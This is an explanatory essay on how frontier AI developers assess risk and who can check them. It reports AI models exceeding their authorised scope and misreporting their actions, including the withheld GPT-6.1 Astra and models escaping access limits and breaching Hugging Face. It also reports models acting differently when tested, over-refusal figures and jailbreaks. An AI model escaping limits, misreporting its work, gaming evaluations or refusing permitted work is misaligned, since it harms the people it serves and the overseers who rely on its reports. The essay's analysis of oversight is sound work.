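# Objective Checks and Balances for Frontier AI Risk Assessment

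## Frontier AI risk assessment and what it means to check it

Frontier AI risk assessment means judging how much harm the most capable AI models could do and whether the precautions around them are good enough. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, do most of this work themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Laws add their own thresholds for computing power and revenue. A developer's own judgment of its models and safeguards is a self-assessment. An outside assessor is any person or body not under the developer's control that evaluates, reviews or audits it, such as a government testing institute or a commercial auditing firm.

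A developer can see everything relevant about its own model but has a financial stake in the assessment's result, while an outsider may have no such stake but see too little to judge. Brundage and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty, and most of the design problems in the field come from trying to give the same assessor both access and credibility.

### The risks

The most familiar risk is misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to run a cyberattack, commit fraud or work on a chemical or biological weapon. Another is unintended behaviour, where a model pursues the wrong goal or fails, and does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. Theft of models is a security risk because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's safeguards.

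Loss of control occurs when people can no longer monitor or correct a system, or when the system resists their attempts to do so. Other taxonomies treat it as a separate category, but Brundage and colleagues classify it as unintended behaviour. They also include harms from prolonged contact between people and chatbots, such as emotional dependence, which company policies only partly cover.

Some of these risks arise before a model reaches any customer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, so Hugging Face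 could see the intrusion but not its cause. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the laboratories could reproduce or verify what the companies described in this and similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta.

### The chain of a risk judgment

A statement such as "the risk from this model is low" depends on a series of smaller decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the stages that older safety-critical industries use, from planning to mitigation. For a frontier model, the practical steps are choosing the risks, setting thresholds, testing, interpreting the results, deciding on release, and publishing, and a single developer can control all of them.

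Each developer chooses which risks to cover in its frontier AI framework, its published policy on how it measures severe risks and what it does when they rise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how much these choices differ. At the end of 2025, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a framework leaves out a risk, it sets no threshold for that risk, and the developer may well not test for it.

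A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a framework or law requires a further step. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, from risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of harm. Aviation uses risk thresholds. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency. Under British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which they set themselves. A capability threshold is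 a proxy for risk, since it doesn't specify how likely anyone is to use the capability or how many people would suffer if they did.

Developers also have a good deal of discretion over testing. Evaluators can easily understate what a model can do if they test it with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. The company also decides whether outsiders run any tests. Charnock and colleagues quote the current frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible".

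Someone then has to interpret the test results. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a test score alone cannot express risk, because risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and a score contains neither. Developers often argue instead from marginal risk, the extra danger compared with a baseline. But they choose different baselines, which include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can rise substantially without any single comparison looking alarming.

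The release decision comes next, and the developer's word may be the only evidence available. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could not verify that the final configuration of the model's cyber safeguards worked. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance, backed by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) that OpenAI had arranged. Decisions to use a model inside the company are even less visible from outside.

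The last step is publication. A developer chooses what to include in its risk report, which presents its case for how large the risks from its current models are. It can also influence what outside assessors publish. Assessors who see confidential material usually work under a private contract, which may give the developer a redaction right, the power to remove non-public information from the assessor's published report.

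The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the clearest written example of this arrangement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. They promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets the companies decide when that last promise applies. They define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors" and go ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risk stays below them. They also promised external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack the models, but for the wider risk assessment they only had to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part.

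A developer can also rewrite the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place (Just Security, 2026). The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what competitors were doing. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The chief scientist's reason is a serious one, but it seems to support rules that bind every competitor at least as well as it supports dropping the pledge.

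### Checks and balances

Applying checks and balances to this chain means dividing its functions among parties with different interests, each able to examine or limit another. A regulator might set the threshold, an independent laboratory might run the tests, and the developer might be accountable for the release. Brundage and colleagues argue for spreading oversight across institutions with different incentives and ways of failing, so that one captured or incompetent body does not cause the others to fail.

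The phrase describes a family of proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in the United States alone. The proposals differ most in how much power the checker has. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accredited private verifiers may help with examination, but only the government imposes binding consequences. Under OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

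Few people in the industry now defend pure self-assessment in public. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* quotes the line "self-assessment is not enough" from Anthropic's policy framework. In the summer of 2026, the chiefs of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* found that they largely agree on the problem but disagree on how much power the US government should have. The main disagreement now is over which parts of risk assessment someone other than the developer should do, and who that should be.

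### Independence, objectivity and competence

People who call for "independent" or "objective" assessment often mean independence, objectivity and competence all at once. Independence means that the assessor has no stake in the result. Objectivity means that another competent assessor, using the same evidence and criteria, would reach the same finding. Brundage and colleagues call this inter-rater reliability and propose it as a measure of audit quality. Competence means that the method measures the risk, which researchers call construct validity when the method is a test.

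An assessment can be independent, objective or competent without being the other two. If a professor with no ties to the industry chats with a model for an afternoon and declares it harmless, her assessment is independent, but a colleague might reach the opposite conclusion, and an afternoon's chat measures very little. If a developer's employee scores the same model on a multiple-choice biology quiz with a fixed answer key, the finding is objective because anyone who repeats the exercise will get the same score. But the employee has a stake in the result, and the quiz tests recall, not the ability to make a weapon. If the developer's senior biosecurity scientist designs a realistic laboratory trial, her assessment is competent, but it is not independent if she owns company shares, and it is not objective if she reaches her verdict by a private judgment that she never writes down.

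Real assessors rarely fit these types exactly, but they have the same gaps. The Tech Policy Press commentary *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* accepts that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry influence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from outside against 65 weighted criteria. Fixed criteria make such scores easier to reproduce, but the scores measure the quality of the documents, and a company with an excellent framework could still have a dangerous model.

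Competence is probably the hardest property to secure. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, describe companies that test narrow tasks and then overstate what the results show, and an outsider who uses the same tests has the same problem. The properties can also conflict. Tighter criteria make findings more repeatable, but they also give developers a fixed target and can turn an assessment into box-ticking. Independence is at risk under "auditee pays", in which the company chooses and pays its assessor, because the assessor's next contract might depend on the verdict even if the fee does not.

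### One claim, three kinds of check

A developer's claim that a model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon is vague unless the developer specifies who would receive the help and what they could have done without it. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, refers to novices with a basic technical background and compares them with people who have the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background and another for help to state programmes.

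An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be kept from doing. Here the evaluators might recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half ordinary search tools, and compare how far each group gets on harmless stand-in tasks. They would want a version of the model without its safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's abilities from its refusals. Either the developer or an outsider can run the test, which produces a result, such as that the two groups did equally well.

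A review is an outside examination of whether the developer's evidence supports its written risk argument. The reviewer may run no tests. She asks whether there were enough participants to detect a difference, whether they had time to learn to use the model, and whether doing "equally well" on the stand-in tasks is good evidence about the ability to make a weapon. How much she can check depends on what the developer discloses. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the more detailed model reports from spring 2025 with a reporting framework called STREAM, to see which parts of the method the developers had included or left out.

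An audit uses non-public information to verify the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. Auditors check logs and interview staff to establish whether the evaluation happened as reported. They also confirm that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested, and check whether the company followed its own framework after seeing the results. The assurance level grades how much confidence the audit can give, based on how much the auditors still have to take on trust. Reviewers can reject an argument even when the evaluation behind it is sound. A persuasive argument can also fail an audit because the company changed the model afterwards.

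The terms "evaluation" and "audit" have no settled usage. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of a model or a company, and they count one early review of a risk report among the first audits at their lowest assurance level.

### From voluntary frameworks to a mandate

Outsiders began checking developers' risk assessments late, and mostly at the developers' invitation. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The Seoul commitments spread the practice in 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary pledge. Four more companies joined the commitments later,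 and by December 2025 twelve had published safety policies. The first outside reviews of developers' risk assessments came in 2025, when METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 introduced the first audit mandate, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

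## How developers assess their own risks

Developers have usually tested a new model, debated the results internally and reached at least a provisional verdict before an outsider sees it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which covers practice among the forum's members, describes two basic stages. Staff first run evaluations, then analyse the results to decide whether the model has a capability that the company has named in advance as intolerable without safeguards. If it does, some frameworks prescribe the safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

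### From tests to a published report

The easiest capability test is to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on standard biology tests, staff can infer that it poses no more biological risk. This rarely helps with a company's best model, which usually outscores all earlier ones. For those models, staff look for bottlenecks, which are skills that experts believe a novice would need but lack, such as practical laboratory technique. If the model can't supply the missing skill, the novice is still held back.

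If no bottleneck remains, the company can simulate the main steps of an attack and compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. A simulation takes far more people and time than a benchmark, but it doesn't depend on the experts having listed the right bottlenecks. Developers often run these tests in parallel or out of order.

Tests of safeguards, which the forum's report leaves out, measure how well a protection resists attempts to get round it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes one leading developer's approach. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. It red-teams these classifiers and pays people who report flaws in them. It also monitors how its staff use its models, and tests the monitoring. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts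 a result from the company's August 2026 risk report that a second filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine alarms. People still have to judge whether that performance is good enough.

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes the model's tests and their results. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report covering all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The report covers each threat model (a specific way in which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe) in turn. For example, the chapter on novel weapons in the February 2026 report describes the threat, then the models' capabilities, then the precautions, and ends with an overall judgment of the risk. Anthropic must also explain why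 it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the danger anyway.

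Anthropic then publishes a redacted version. It may remove material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous details from the public, and it promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

### Checks inside the company

The simplest internal check is to have different people build a model and assess it, so that engineers don't grade a model they are trying to ship. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this separation of duties, along with enough staff and time for the assessors and clear responsibility for acting on what they find. But the separation is limited, because both teams eventually answer to the same chief executive, who at Anthropic also shares the final decision.

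Whistleblowing channels let staff report concerns without going through their managers. Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

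Anthropic also shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, which probably matters as much as the hotline. These employees can compare it with the public version and object if the redactions mislead, so a crude cover-up would be difficult. Neither measure helps much when staff notice a problem but don't realise that it needs reporting. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents, the US congressman Greg Casar cited OpenAI's admission that an internal team had observed unauthorised communication by its models in late May 2026. Nobody had escalated the matter.

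### Internal audit

A company can also employ internal auditors to look for such problems routinely. They examine whether its governance, risk management and controls work, and they report directly to the board rather than through the managers they examine. Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what it could look like at an AI developer.

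One proposal is to audit the model, the systems around it, and the developer's governance. Model audits would check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect real behaviour and whether classifiers reliably block harmful outputs. They give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people invent new attacks. System audits would check access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response in live use. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills for this, and the findings stay valid longer. Governance audits would examine who can approve a release, who can override a safety decision, and whether warnings reach the people who need them. These audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid the longest.

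Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can give different people different levels of access, from organisation charts up to code and raw logs. How often to audit depends on what is being audited. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's behaviour would often cover a model the company has already replaced, while an annual review of the board's procedures might be enough.

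Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as a complement to outside assessment. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research mostly test particular capabilities and behaviours. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether a developer's wider controls worked, whether it complied with its own framework, or how it used powerful models before release. Internal auditors would have continuous access to all of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board, but signatories can choose who does the work.

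The main weakness of internal auditing is independence. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that in-house teams raise more doubts about independence than outside firms do, and they cite Schuett's earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Internal auditors also report to the board, so the public may never learn what they find. The proposal is based on auditing standards and practice in other sectors, so it is unclear how well it would work at an AI developer.

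### The case for self-assessment

Much of the evidence about a model exists only inside the company that made it. To find out whether its models could replace its researchers, Anthropic tested how often a model could identify the cause of technical problems that its staff had already solved. No outsider could have built this test without the company's records. An unreleased model called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent of the problems, thezvi reports, below the 85 per cent that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute for its research staff.

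Developers also employ many of the people best able to interpret such results. These employees know how the model was trained, which tests have become too easy for it and where it tends to behave oddly. Outside review of a whole risk report is a much newer practice. Anthropic's policy calls it "an experiment" because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

Developers can also assess their own models faster than outside reviewers can. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, more than a quarter of the typical time between major models. Its own staff can work on a model throughout its development and act on a finding the same day.

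Security is also a concern, because every person who sees an unreleased model, its training methods or the weak points of its safeguards is another possible source of a leak. Gomez and colleagues accept that technical access makes an audit both better and riskier, and that using in-house teams reduces the risk of leaks.

The developer's access and expertise are strong reasons for it to do most of the work, but much weaker reasons for it to make the final judgment, since an outsider can check a test without having designed it. They also help only if the company uses them to look for problems and acts on what it finds.

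### The case against it

Developers have a financial incentive to conclude that their models are safe. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the risks. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A delayed release costs revenue now, whereas a catastrophe, though it would also ruin the company, is uncertain and would mostly harm other people. Boeing also had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after its own employees had helped to certify the model.

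Experts at a developer are still subject to this pressure because they have wide discretion over what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Its August risk report said that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

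Anthropic (2026) says in its policy changelog that the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about, and that may well be right. Thezvi considers the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He also argues that companies should face a much higher bar for changing their rules, especially when a pending event prompts the change. A reader can't easily tell an improved definition from a convenient one. The change needed approval only from Anthropic's board, in consultation with the trust.

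Developers have discretion in interpreting their own policies, even when the wording stays the same. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, to a group of launch partners, and later to about 40 more organisations. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the first step counted as a public release, so Anthropic owed the public a discussion of the risks at that point. The policy did not define "public release". The paper's reading seems at least plausible, but no neutral party has the job of deciding between it and the company's.

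Discretion can also make a company more cautious. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" after a run of security incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Senior staff had argued on both sides. The labels have no strict definitions, so another competent assessor with the same evidence might have picked either one.

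Developers choose what to publish, and readers can only partly see what has been left out. Anthropic omitted some caveats about its ten main controls against model theft from the public version of its August report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the redactions affect six of the ten, and that readers can't tell which six. There are good security reasons for withholding such details, but a developer could also redact an embarrassing fact, and the public version would look much the same.

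Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for a reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's own leaders or trustees decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The trust can also request a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report. In its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency and adds that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), found that a staff survey in the February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

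Finally, staff review their colleagues' work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic employees, Ziegler and Hubinger, wrote a separate internal review, and METR also reviewed the report. Publishing the internal review under their names gave Ziegler and Hubinger some reason to be candid. But internal reviewers share an employer, and probably many assumptions, with the colleagues whose work they review.

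For the August report, Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether a draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it flagged the obvious conflict of interest, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but kept the redaction. This looks like a promising way to search a large internal record, but it is a poor source of independence, since the company built the reviewer, gave it the task and decided what to do with its answer.

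### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Both faults matter more in a model that works with little supervision, and OpenAI had designed this one to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

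OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, found that it lied and cheated, and cancelled its planned launch, apparently with no regulator forcing it to. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own bad results. The cancellation was a limited sacrifice, though, because OpenAI still had plenty to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A company with nothing else to offer, or with a rival about to overtake it, would face a harder choice.

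One cancelled launch also doesn't show how narrowly earlier models cleared the bar, or whether OpenAI would hold to it next time. The faults Jain described showed up in a comparison with the previous model. Staff can easily spot a model that does worse than its predecessor, but the same comparison would miss a fault that both models share.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's own assessment missed a fault in its safeguards. In May 2025 the company deployed its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 risk report. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that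 many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly basic attacker.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and, according to ai.rud.is, also the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so there were no records that might have exposed the fault. During those eleven months Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, which rated the relevant risk as "very low" and did not consider the contractor platforms. The company has since revised that rating to "low".

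Nobody seems to have used the gap to work on a weapon. Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

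Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. Thezvi, who began as a sceptic of these reports, thinks the company revealed a good deal it did not have to. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable, so we can't conclude that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than its competitors'. But the episode is strong evidence against the claim that full access is enough. Anthropic had access to every relevant system for eleven months and missed the fault because it had not thought to look at the contractor platforms.

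An outsider would not necessarily have done better. A reviewer working only from the February report would not have learned about the platforms, because the report did not mention them. Gomez and colleagues describe an auditor who checks whether logging works in live systems. Such an auditor would have had a better chance, since a channel with millions of exchanges and no classifier records should look strange. The auditor could work inside or outside the company, as long as they had access to the systems and did not assume the developer's list of risks was complete.

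The reassuring result of the search also depends on how well the search worked, and another of Anthropic's searches that summer was incomplete. The company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and in July it disclosed three. Anthropic (2026) later reported in its assessment of those incidents that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Its staff found the missing set in August while assembling material to share with METR.

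## Who can check a developer

The missing transcripts show that an outside assessor can improve a developer's work before reading any of it. How much more the assessor helps after reading the work depends on its job and on what kind of organisation it is.

### What outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member companies use outside assessors. Some outside assessors confirm the developer's work, some test its conclusions with their own methods, and some supply expertise or staff the developer lacks.

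Assessors can confirm a developer's results by rerunning its tests. They seldom have time to rerun everything, so they usually pick results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They need a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules. Reruns often reveal small faults, such as a coding error or a score that changes sharply when someone rewords the question. Assessors can also examine a test's design without running it, and ask, for example, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. This catches a badly chosen test but misses a bug in the code that ran it. Assessors can also review the whole risk argument, as METR did for the sabotage report by Bowman and colleagues.

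The forum uses "robustness" to mean testing by independent methods. The assessors start from the developer's conclusion, choose their own tests, and may attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. This is probably the best way to find a hazard that the developer's tests were not designed to detect.

Outside experts can usefully contribute to a company's self-assessment, but this is hardly a check on the company. If a company hires a biologist to design a test, she fills a gap in its expertise, but she isn't asked to check whether its claims are true. Readers often can't tell whether outsiders supplied expertise or checked a developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind often refers to outside assessment without naming the assessors.

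The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near one might also need independent tests. This is a sensible way to ration scarce assessors. But the developer's own tests usually determine how near the model is judged to be, so a developer that underestimates its model will also get less outside scrutiny.

### Government institutes

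Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently called CAISI), so neither needs fees from developers. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in some exercises saw internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The testers found safety problems that the developers fixed before release.

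The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the institute's first year, sets out a plan for escalating tests. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two devising attacks and probing by hand for abilities the automated tests missed. After a large jump, experts attack the model at length, and volunteers may attempt tasks with and without the model's help. State evaluators can also base tests on sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which a private firm would struggle to obtain. Even so, the institute thought the science too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe.

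The British institute depends on cooperation from both developers and the American government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. It wanted American reviewers to go first, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may now submit their models again,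 though submission is still voluntary.

CAISI has less money and less independence from politicians. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on model safety. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money.

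A June 2026 US executive order set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing those abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had not released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy makes sense for a list of working attacks, but it also means that government assessors could have the best evidence about a model while telling the public less than other assessors do. The British institute publishes more than its counterparts, though Brundage and colleagues describe the amount as limited.

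### Non-profit evaluators

Most non-profit evaluators specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for looking inside a model. Philanthropists and developers provide most of the field's funding. Many evaluators get only the access that any customer has. METR and Apollo Research have had more, but as of January 2026 the only privileged access Brundage and colleagues knew of, beyond ordinary testing, consisted of a few internal documents, chains of thought, versions of models without safety training, private company statements and a single staff interview.

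Non-profits are good at raising uncomfortable questions that nobody pays them to ask. In August 2026, for example, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously and reason at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to spot. Even a careful test can give a misleading result if a model behaves differently with its testers.

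Outside assessors need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, say that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise that access. Assessors also specialise, which leaves gaps. For example, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

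### Commercial auditors and testing firms

Developers already hire commercial firms to check their ordinary information security, and specialists such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs to attack their models' safeguards. The developer pays, and the contract determines what the firm can see. In principle, the firm could see almost everything, since companies in other industries routinely show confidential records to financial auditors and let security testers into their systems.

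Large professional firms can turn a check into a routine that hundreds of people can follow, and they can spread the cost of expertise over many clients. They are much better prepared for conventional security than for problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights or resisting attacks that exploit how a model learns. A large firm might therefore lead an audit and subcontract the technical parts to specialists. Brundage and colleagues favour this arrangement as long as the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit.

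A commercial auditor is likely to stay within the agreed scope, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors chosen by the company they audit as lenient. But the client does not have to be the developer. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark should help government agencies judge models. An agency can use a private firm's expertise in this way without letting the developer choose the assessor.

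### Rival developers

A competing developer has the specialists, computing power and private tests that most other outsiders lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) says it otherwise used Anthropic's public interface, so it had roughly the same access to the models as a customer.

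OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a system's standing instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. On tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off.

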